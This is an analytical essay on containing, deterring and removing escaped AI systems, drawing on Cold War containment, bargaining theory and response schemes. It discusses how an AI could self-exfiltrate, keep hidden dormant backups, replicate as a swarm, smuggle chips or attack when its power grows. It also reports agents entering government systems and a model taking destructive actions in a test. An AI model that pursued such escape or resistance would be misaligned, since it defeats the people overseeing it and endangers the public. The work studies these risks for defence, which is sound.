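Deterrence can work only if the AI has something to lose and expects to keep it by staying put. Suppose it values safe possession of its data centre at 100 and successful expansion at 300. An attempt to expand has a 20% chance of success, and people will destroy the AI if the attempt fails. Trying to expand is then worth 60 on average. If the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that people will leave it alone as long as it stays put, staying is worth 90 and deterrence holds. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, staying is worth 50 and it will try to expand.

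People can ruin deterrence by making it obvious that they intend to destroy the AI whatever it does. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers have neglected this danger. They worry about an AI that pursues its assigned objective in harmful ways, but an AI might also attack people because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

Backup copies weaken deterrence too. Suppose the AI has a hidden copy elsewhere that would preserve half the value of its present position if people destroyed the data centre. If the AI has a 90% chance of being left alone, staying is now worth 95 but trying to expand is worth 100, so a threat that deterred it when it had no copy no longer works.

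An AI that ran a country could threaten millions of people, while its opponents would have no AI population to threaten in return. Even a strike on its computers could kill many people if the data centres were inside cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends building AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would make such a strike less deadly and the threat of one more believable.

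The recommendation is part of a theory about rival governments called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Under this theory, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat deters the officials who decide whether to go ahead with the project. It can make a government more careful before a loss of control, but threatening those officials does little afterwards because they no longer direct the AI.

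The theory does suggest a way that containing an AI could fail. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. If ten governments wanted to contain the AI and an eleventh preferred to bomb it, the AI could not rely on the ten to keep it safe. The governments would need to agree among themselves before they could offer the AI a believable reason to stay put.

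### Chips as the new controlled goods

The Cold War model fits AI best when applied to chips. An AI can copy software easily, but it can't copy chips, and factories that make advanced ones depend on machines and materials from several countries. If an AI lost 10% of its chips to faults each year and could not replace them, it would have fewer than half left after seven years.

Kennan's cable suggests a limit to export denial. He expected the Soviet Union to aim for economic self-sufficiency together with the countries it dominated, and an embargo does less harm to an opponent that imports little. An AI with one data centre would be far from self-sufficient, but one that controlled a large industrial country could repair its power stations and make many spare parts. It would still struggle to make the best chips.

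Smuggling is the other weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and building in features that reveal a chip's location. They propose this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records would help against an AI. The AI might well be able to pay smugglers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and they expect an escaped AI could use the same methods.

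An embargo also limits only the amount of hardware an AI has, so the AI could still improve its algorithms. If it doubled their efficiency and lost a tenth of its processors each year, its effective compute would still grow by 80% a year. An AI under export denial could therefore still become more dangerous.

### Whether time would weaken an AI

Most of Kennan's reasons for expecting Soviet decline don't apply to an AI. It has no tired population of its own, and it doesn't grow old and die. But it could face something like a succession crisis when it trains a more capable model to replace itself, because the new model might not share its aims.

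If the AI held a country, it would depend on the people there to maintain its power stations and replace its processors. They might strike, sabotage equipment or pass information to its opponents. This dependence is the closest parallel to Kennan's argument, and it would be strongest in the early years, before robots could do the work. People might also come to accept the AI if it ran the country well.

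| | Soviet Union | AI that holds data centres or a country | Agents hidden on scattered servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | Land and sea frontiers | Walls, cables and frontiers, which a copied file can cross | None |
| Assets to threaten | Cities, armed forces and the regime itself | Data centres and power supply, unless it has backups | Only the copies that people have found |
| Imports to deny | Advanced machines and electronics | Chips and spare parts | Rented computing, which many companies sell |
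| Reasons to weaken | Exhaustion, an uneven economy and struggles over succession | Worn-out hardware, local resistance and risky successors | Steady removal of copies |

Containment is a poor model for scattered agents. They have no border to guard and little that people can threaten, so the epidemic models describe them better.

### The comparison with North Korea

In the 2024 exchange over autonomous replication, Ngo compared worrying about escaped agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea could cause trouble, he wrote, but it would always be a much smaller danger than the race and would fall further behind as the two leaders advanced. If they found the political will to end their race, they could easily deal with North Korea too, for example through Chinese pressure.

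The comparison with North Korea works well for relative strength, since the country is poor and isolated and nobody expects it to conquer the world. It is less reassuring about absolute danger. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and despite heavy sanctions and falling behind other countries, it still has nuclear weapons and its government remains in power.

Pressure from a patron state would also work poorly against a rogue AI. China can pressure North Korea because it is the country's neighbour and main trading partner, and because North Korea has a government to pressure. Escaped agents on hundreds of rented servers have no such patron. An AI that controlled a country might have one if a friendly government sold it electricity or chips.

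North Korea therefore better supports the view that a localized loss of control could last than the view that it wouldn't matter. It has stayed within its borders for decades, and other countries have learned to live with the danger, partly because a war to remove the regime would put millions of South Koreans at risk.

### Why a growing AI makes peace difficult

Whether containment lasts depends heavily on how both sides expect their strength to change. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One of his answers is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a particular bargain to war, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

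Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. A side that is weak today but growing fast would like to avoid war by promising its opponent a good share later, but once it is strong, it could take that share back. The opponent can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

Suppose people and an AI dispute a country whose resources are worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy 20% of the total, leaving 160 for the winner. People would have a 90% chance of winning, so war would give them 144 on average.

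If people wait, the AI can offer them at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second, it has to leave them only what they could expect from a war at that point, which is 80 multiplied by their chance of winning.

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| People's chance of winning a war in the second period | 80% | 30% |
| People's average return from war now | 144 | 144 |
| The most they can get by waiting | 100 + 64 = 164 | 100 + 24 = 124 |
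| Better choice for people | Wait | Fight now |

With fast growth, both sides would gain if the AI could credibly promise people at least 44 in the second period. The AI could then keep up to 56, while a war now would give it only 16 on average. But everyone knows that the AI will be able to leave people only 24 without provoking a war, so people have no reason to believe the promise. In this example, people prefer to fight now if they expect their chance of winning to fall below 55%.

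Slow growth avoids a sudden reason to fight, but it doesn't keep the AI contained. If people's chance of winning fell by a few percentage points every year, the drop in any single year might not justify a war, but people would still end up with very little. The loss of control would spread peacefully, through one concession after another. For containment to last, the AI's growth has to be slow and eventually stop.

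### What could prevent an early war

How much a war would destroy matters as much as how fast the AI grows. If war destroyed half the resources instead of 20%, fighting in the first period would give people only 90 on average. The AI could offer them more than that in the first period alone, so they would have no reason to attack however fast it grew. An AI in a crowded country, where a war would destroy more, may therefore be safer from attack than one in an isolated data centre.

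The Cold War only partly fits this pattern. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949, and it could expect its advantage to shrink. According to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, Kennan's policy promised success in the long run without a preventive war. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so a commitment problem tempts states to fight but does not make war certain. Israel did attack an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when it had much less to lose by doing so.

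The same problem also arises if developers' AI improves faster than the escaped AI. The escaped AI is then the declining side, and it may doubt any promise to leave it alone once people are strong enough to remove it. Suppose it expects to lose everything in the second period. An AI with a 10% chance of winning would then expect only 16 from war, so people can keep it peaceful by leaving it at least that much in the first period. An AI with a 70% chance would expect 112, which is more than people can offer, so it will attack. People should therefore begin containment while the AI is weak, and avoid restricting it so severely that it has nothing left to lose.

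Kennan thought Soviet leaders could wait because they believed time was on their side, whereas an AI that expected to become obsolete would believe time was against it.

### Goldstein's proposals and their limits

Goldstein applies the same theory to AI with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little risk, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain. Within that range, he thinks war is fairly likely. More compute and data steadily improve AI systems, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly improve itself. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. Letting the AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, while accepting an off switch would make it much weaker.

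He therefore proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Nobody could impose such a limit directly on an escaped AI. People could limit its chips and might be able to inspect its data centre if it agreed, but they could not easily tell whether it had found a better algorithm.

Goldstein also thinks that war is more likely when the sides disagree about who would win, and that AI makes such disagreement likely because its abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind. He recommends better measurement, which would help if people were overconfident. But Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew surer that it could not satisfy him, and that it did not go to war in 1939 out of a misunderstanding of how much he wanted. Better measurement of an AI could likewise convince people that they ought to attack soon.

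He also proposes trade, since both sides would lose it in a war. Trade conflicts with export denial, however. An AI that sold useful research and bought food for the people it ruled would have more to lose, but it would also have more money for smuggled chips. People could reduce the conflict between the two policies by trading only in goods that don't help the AI compute.

### When containment would last

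Powell describes a second route to war, unrelated to rapid growth. A state may decide that eliminating a threat would be cheaper than continuing to pay for deterrence. Suppose containing an AI costs $10 billion a year, removing it would cost $150 billion including the expected damage, and governments discount future costs by 5% a year. Containing it forever has a present cost of $200 billion, so removal is cheaper. If they expect the AI to collapse after 15 years, the present cost of containment falls to about $104 billion, and containment is cheaper. Kennan's prediction of eventual Soviet decline was therefore important to the containment policy, because without it governments would have had less reason to keep waiting.

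Containment is most plausible for an AI that holds one known site or country, has a fixed supply of chips, improves slowly without new ones, and would lose nearly everything if it tried to expand. People would also need to find removing the AI much more expensive than guarding it. These conditions could all hold for a system only moderately more capable than those of 2026, particularly if it was entrenched in a populated country. They are much less likely to hold for an AI that is good at AI research.

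Even then, containment would be metastable because it would depend on constant effort by several governments. Kennan thought success against the Soviet Union would depend on how united and firm the West was. If each of five supplier countries had a 2% chance per year of breaking the embargo, the chance of no breach in 44 years would be about 1%. A policy meant to last that long would have to survive occasional breaches, as CoCom did.

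A breach that delivered a few hundred chips might be tolerable, since people could detect the AI's larger power consumption and tighten the embargo. A breakthrough in the AI's algorithms would be more dangerous, because the AI could quickly grow stronger without any change in the number of chips its opponents were counting.

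## Removing an escaped AI, and the arrival of new ones

Few escaped AI systems would control a country or anything else that protected them from attack, so people would usually try to remove them. The difficulty depends on where the system runs and how much damage people will accept to reach it. Even many successful removals may not end the problem, because developers may lose control of other systems in the meantime.

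### Three classes of response

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a response scheme that targets the five kinds of infrastructure he thinks an advanced AI depends on. Cutting off any one of them should stop a system from operating worldwide, though it might still survive in one region.

The scheme has three classes of response, which differ in how much infrastructure people have to disrupt.

| Class | What people do | Main cost |
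|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems or close a single data centre | Mostly limited to one site |
| 1 | Shut down cloud regions, split or disconnect networks, disable robots | Severe economic damage, and possibly broken supply chains within days |
| 2 | Cut off power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

People should move up a class only when the AI threatens roughly as much damage as the stronger response would cause. Gruetzemacher expects the step from Class 0 to Class 1 to be very large. If closing one data centre doesn't stop a system, it is probably running in a great many places, and closing two or three more is unlikely to help.

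He recommends different methods for accidents and for deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can intervene. Automatic cut-offs, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly, suit this case because the danger ends once the systems stop interacting. Against an AI that resists, people should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

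### How long four kinds of escape would last

Gruetzemacher divides cases of deliberate resistance into four types, according to how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. He gives no durations, so the durations in the table are estimates based on the incidents and computer worms described earlier.

| Case | Capability | Entrenchment | Probable duration | How it ends |
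|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue | Low | Low | Days to months | Somebody notices it and shuts it down |
| Self-exfiltration window | High | Low | Days to weeks | People remove the system, or it secures backups |
| Swarm of replicating agents | Low to moderate | High | Years | It slowly declines, if it ends at all |
| Entrenched rogue AI | High | High | Indefinite | It spreads generally, or people accept the cost of removing it |

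A nuisance rogue AI would probably go unnoticed for most of the time it runs, since it is easy to shut down once somebody finds it. The self-exfiltration window is short because a capable system would quickly find more computers to run on. An entrenched rogue AI might stay local if people contained it, but it would be the most likely of the four cases to cause a general loss of control.

The swarm is the best candidate for a loss of control that lasts and stays bounded. Each agent is unsophisticated, but there are many of them and they replace their losses. The Conficker worm, which was far less adaptable, was still on nearly a million machines after six years. Class 1 measures would also work poorly against a swarm, because they assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, and agents on household devices might not.

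A swarm could also survive because removing it is too expensive. Suppose a swarm does $2 billion of damage a year, and removing it requires a network shutdown that costs $50 billion. If governments discount future costs by 5% a year, even damage that continues forever is worth only $40 billion today, so they would leave the swarm alone. But if there is also a 2% chance that it will later cause a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage rises by $20 billion to $60 billion, and removal becomes worthwhile. A government that counted only the damage so far could tolerate a small loss of control for years and miss the best time to end it.

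### Why a contained system may come back

Removal takes two steps in Gruetzemacher's scheme. *Containment* stops the AI from operating freely, and *neutralization* eliminates it. People need to finish neutralization before they lift the restrictions.

An escaped AI is hard to remove mainly because a dormant copy is only a stored file. It sends no messages and uses no processing power, so a search for suspicious activity will miss it. An AI might leave such copies deliberately, but it could also return without any preparation if machines that people had disconnected or switched off started running it again when the network or power came back.

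A search has to be extremely thorough to find every copy. If there are 20 dormant copies and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 12% chance of finding them all. For a 90% chance of finding all 20, they would need a 99.5% chance of finding each.

The restrictions cost money every day that the search continues. Suppose they cost $2 billion a day and the AI's return would cost $500 billion. Another month of searching would then cost about $60 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a return by at least 12 percentage points. Once investigators have found the copies that are easiest to find, another month may not lower the chance that much. A sensible government might therefore lift the restrictions while it still thought a copy could exist.

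The surest remedies would be to keep the restrictions permanently or to replace the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts people would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. He also suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" to check them, which would cost much less. Governments could also reconnect one region at a time, so that a copy that became active again would at first reach only that region.

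### Shutting down the internet and other drastic options

If an AI has already spread worldwide, people may consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools for hunting down the escaped AI's copies or crowding them out. He told Vox that in discussions of catastrophic AI, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

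A nuclear explosion in space creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

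Vermeer thinks this could work only if the pulse damaged enough electronics, enough weapons were available, the damage hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, and no nuclear power mistook the explosions for an attack. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If people knew which data centres the AI was running in, they could cut the power to them instead.

He considers three ways to shut down the internet:

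- **Stopping the routing of traffic between networks.** The United States would have to take control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** This is more feasible, because 12 organizations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the directory had expired. But an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
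- **Physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks people could disrupt most traffic by disabling the most important sites, but could not disconnect everything in time.

None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find the copies and organize the search without the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and advance planning.

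His pessimism doesn't apply to a loss of control that is still localized. He deliberately left out local measures, such as splitting a network or cutting power to a data centre, which one owner or government can order at much lower cost. His findings are therefore a good reason to remove an AI while it is still in a few known places.

### When new systems keep escaping

Even if people eventually removed every escaped AI, there could nearly always be one at large. Suppose four systems escape each year and each remains at large for three months. The average number at large is

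4 escapes per year × 0.25 years = 1.

People eventually remove each escaped AI, but the problem persists because new ones escape. If escapes occur at random, at least one system is at large about 63% of the time. If people removed each system within a month, this would fall to 28%.

The average number of escaped AIs is stable, as in Cadotte's equation for unauthorized copies. An extra escape raises the number to two until one is removed, and if the number falls to zero, the next escape brings it back to one.

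No AI is known to have fully escaped, so both numbers are only illustrative. Three months is plausible, however, because people can take that long just to learn what an AI has done. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the prime minister made this public on 24 September. Unidentified agents tried to hack the website of Canada's national archives in May and June, but researchers did not report this to the Canadian government until 28 September. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI's abilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control. Gruetzemacher's scheme leaves out detection, although no response can begin without it.

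Each escape also carries some risk of a general loss of control. If that risk is 2%, the chance that at least one of the 40 escapes in ten years runs out of control is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%.

The balance is therefore metastable. It would last 50 escapes on average, or twelve and a half years. To keep the ten-year risk below 10%, people would have to reduce the risk per escape to about 0.26% or limit escapes to about one every two years.

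If the danger is proportional to the time a system spends at large, halving that time to six weeks through faster removal would halve both the average number at large and the risk per escape. The ten-year risk would then fall from 55% to 33%.

### Living in a state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues raise a similar concern without assuming a particular number of escapes. They expect society to enter a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI has, or could obtain, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People might create this state by giving AI systems more access for profit or military advantage. An AI might also get around its restrictions and gain the access itself.

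Misalignment could then trigger a loss of control, and so could a *pure malfunction*, in which a system stops working as intended for some other reason. For instance, when users asked older GPT models about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. This fault was harmless, but people often discover such faults only after they occur. Solving misalignment would therefore not remove the danger completely.

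In a state of vulnerability, a loss of control may happen immediately, later or never. Stix and colleagues think nobody could prove in advance that it would never happen, and they say every deployment carries a risk. They recommend assuming that the loss of control is only suspended, and keeping it in "perennial suspension" through testing, limits on what AI systems may do, constant monitoring and emergency plans.

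This standard is very demanding. If companies made 1,000 risky deployments a year and four of them led to escapes, their safeguards would have worked 99.6% of the time, yet an average of one escaped system would still be at large at any time. Removal is a second defence if suspension fails, so a single failure need not be a catastrophe, but both would have to keep working for as long as people used such systems.

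Stix and colleagues go too far in treating an eventual loss of control as almost inevitable. Repeated risks add up to near certainty if each one stays above some minimum, but not if they shrink quickly enough. If the 2% risk per escape halved every year, the total chance of an escape running out of control would never exceed about 15%.

### Risks that change and escapes that come together

The 55% figure is based on the assumptions that every escape carries the same risk and that escapes are independent. Other assumptions give very different results, even at the same rate of four escapes a year.

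| Risk that an escape runs out of control | Chance that at least one does in ten years |
|---|---|
| Always 2% | 55% |
| 2% in the first year, then halving every year | 15% |
| 2% in the first year, then rising by a fifth every year | 88% |
| Either 0% for all escapes or 4% for all, with equal probability | 40% |

The risk could rise or fall. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those Mythos 5 took in the UK institute's test, according to the Associated Press. But newer models are also more capable, so one that escaped could be harder to contain.

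The number of escapes per year is unlikely to stay constant either. Hindustan Times reports that the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. That rate would mean more than 4,000 incidents a year, so the count must include many events far less serious than an escape. The reports also came in surges, perhaps partly because people were paying more attention at those times.

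The assumption that escapes are independent is the weaker one, since the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta all happened in tests with the same firm. If one shared fault released four systems at the same time each year, the average number at large would still be one, but all four would be at large for three months and none for the other nine. If this overloaded the responders so much that each removal took six months, the average would rise to two. However, repairing the shared fault would prevent all four escapes.

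A first escape lowers the risk from the next one by warning defenders. But it may also raise that risk by leaving behind passwords or dormant copies that later systems can use, as happened with the key material at OpenAI.

The last row of the table describes uncertainty about a factor that all escapes share, such as whether defenders can always remove current systems. This uncertainty lowers the ten-year risk from 55% to 40%, although the average risk per escape is still 2%. It also lets people learn from experience. After ten years and 40 escapes without a disaster, the probability that such escapes are harmless would rise from 50% to 84%. If people knew that the risk per escape was exactly 2%, they would learn nothing about the next escape from the same ten years.

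That reassurance would apply only to similar systems in similar conditions. Stix and colleagues point out that the risk changes whenever an AI's abilities, access or surroundings change. If developers release a much more capable model in the eleventh year, the 40 earlier removals will be weak evidence that people could remove it too.
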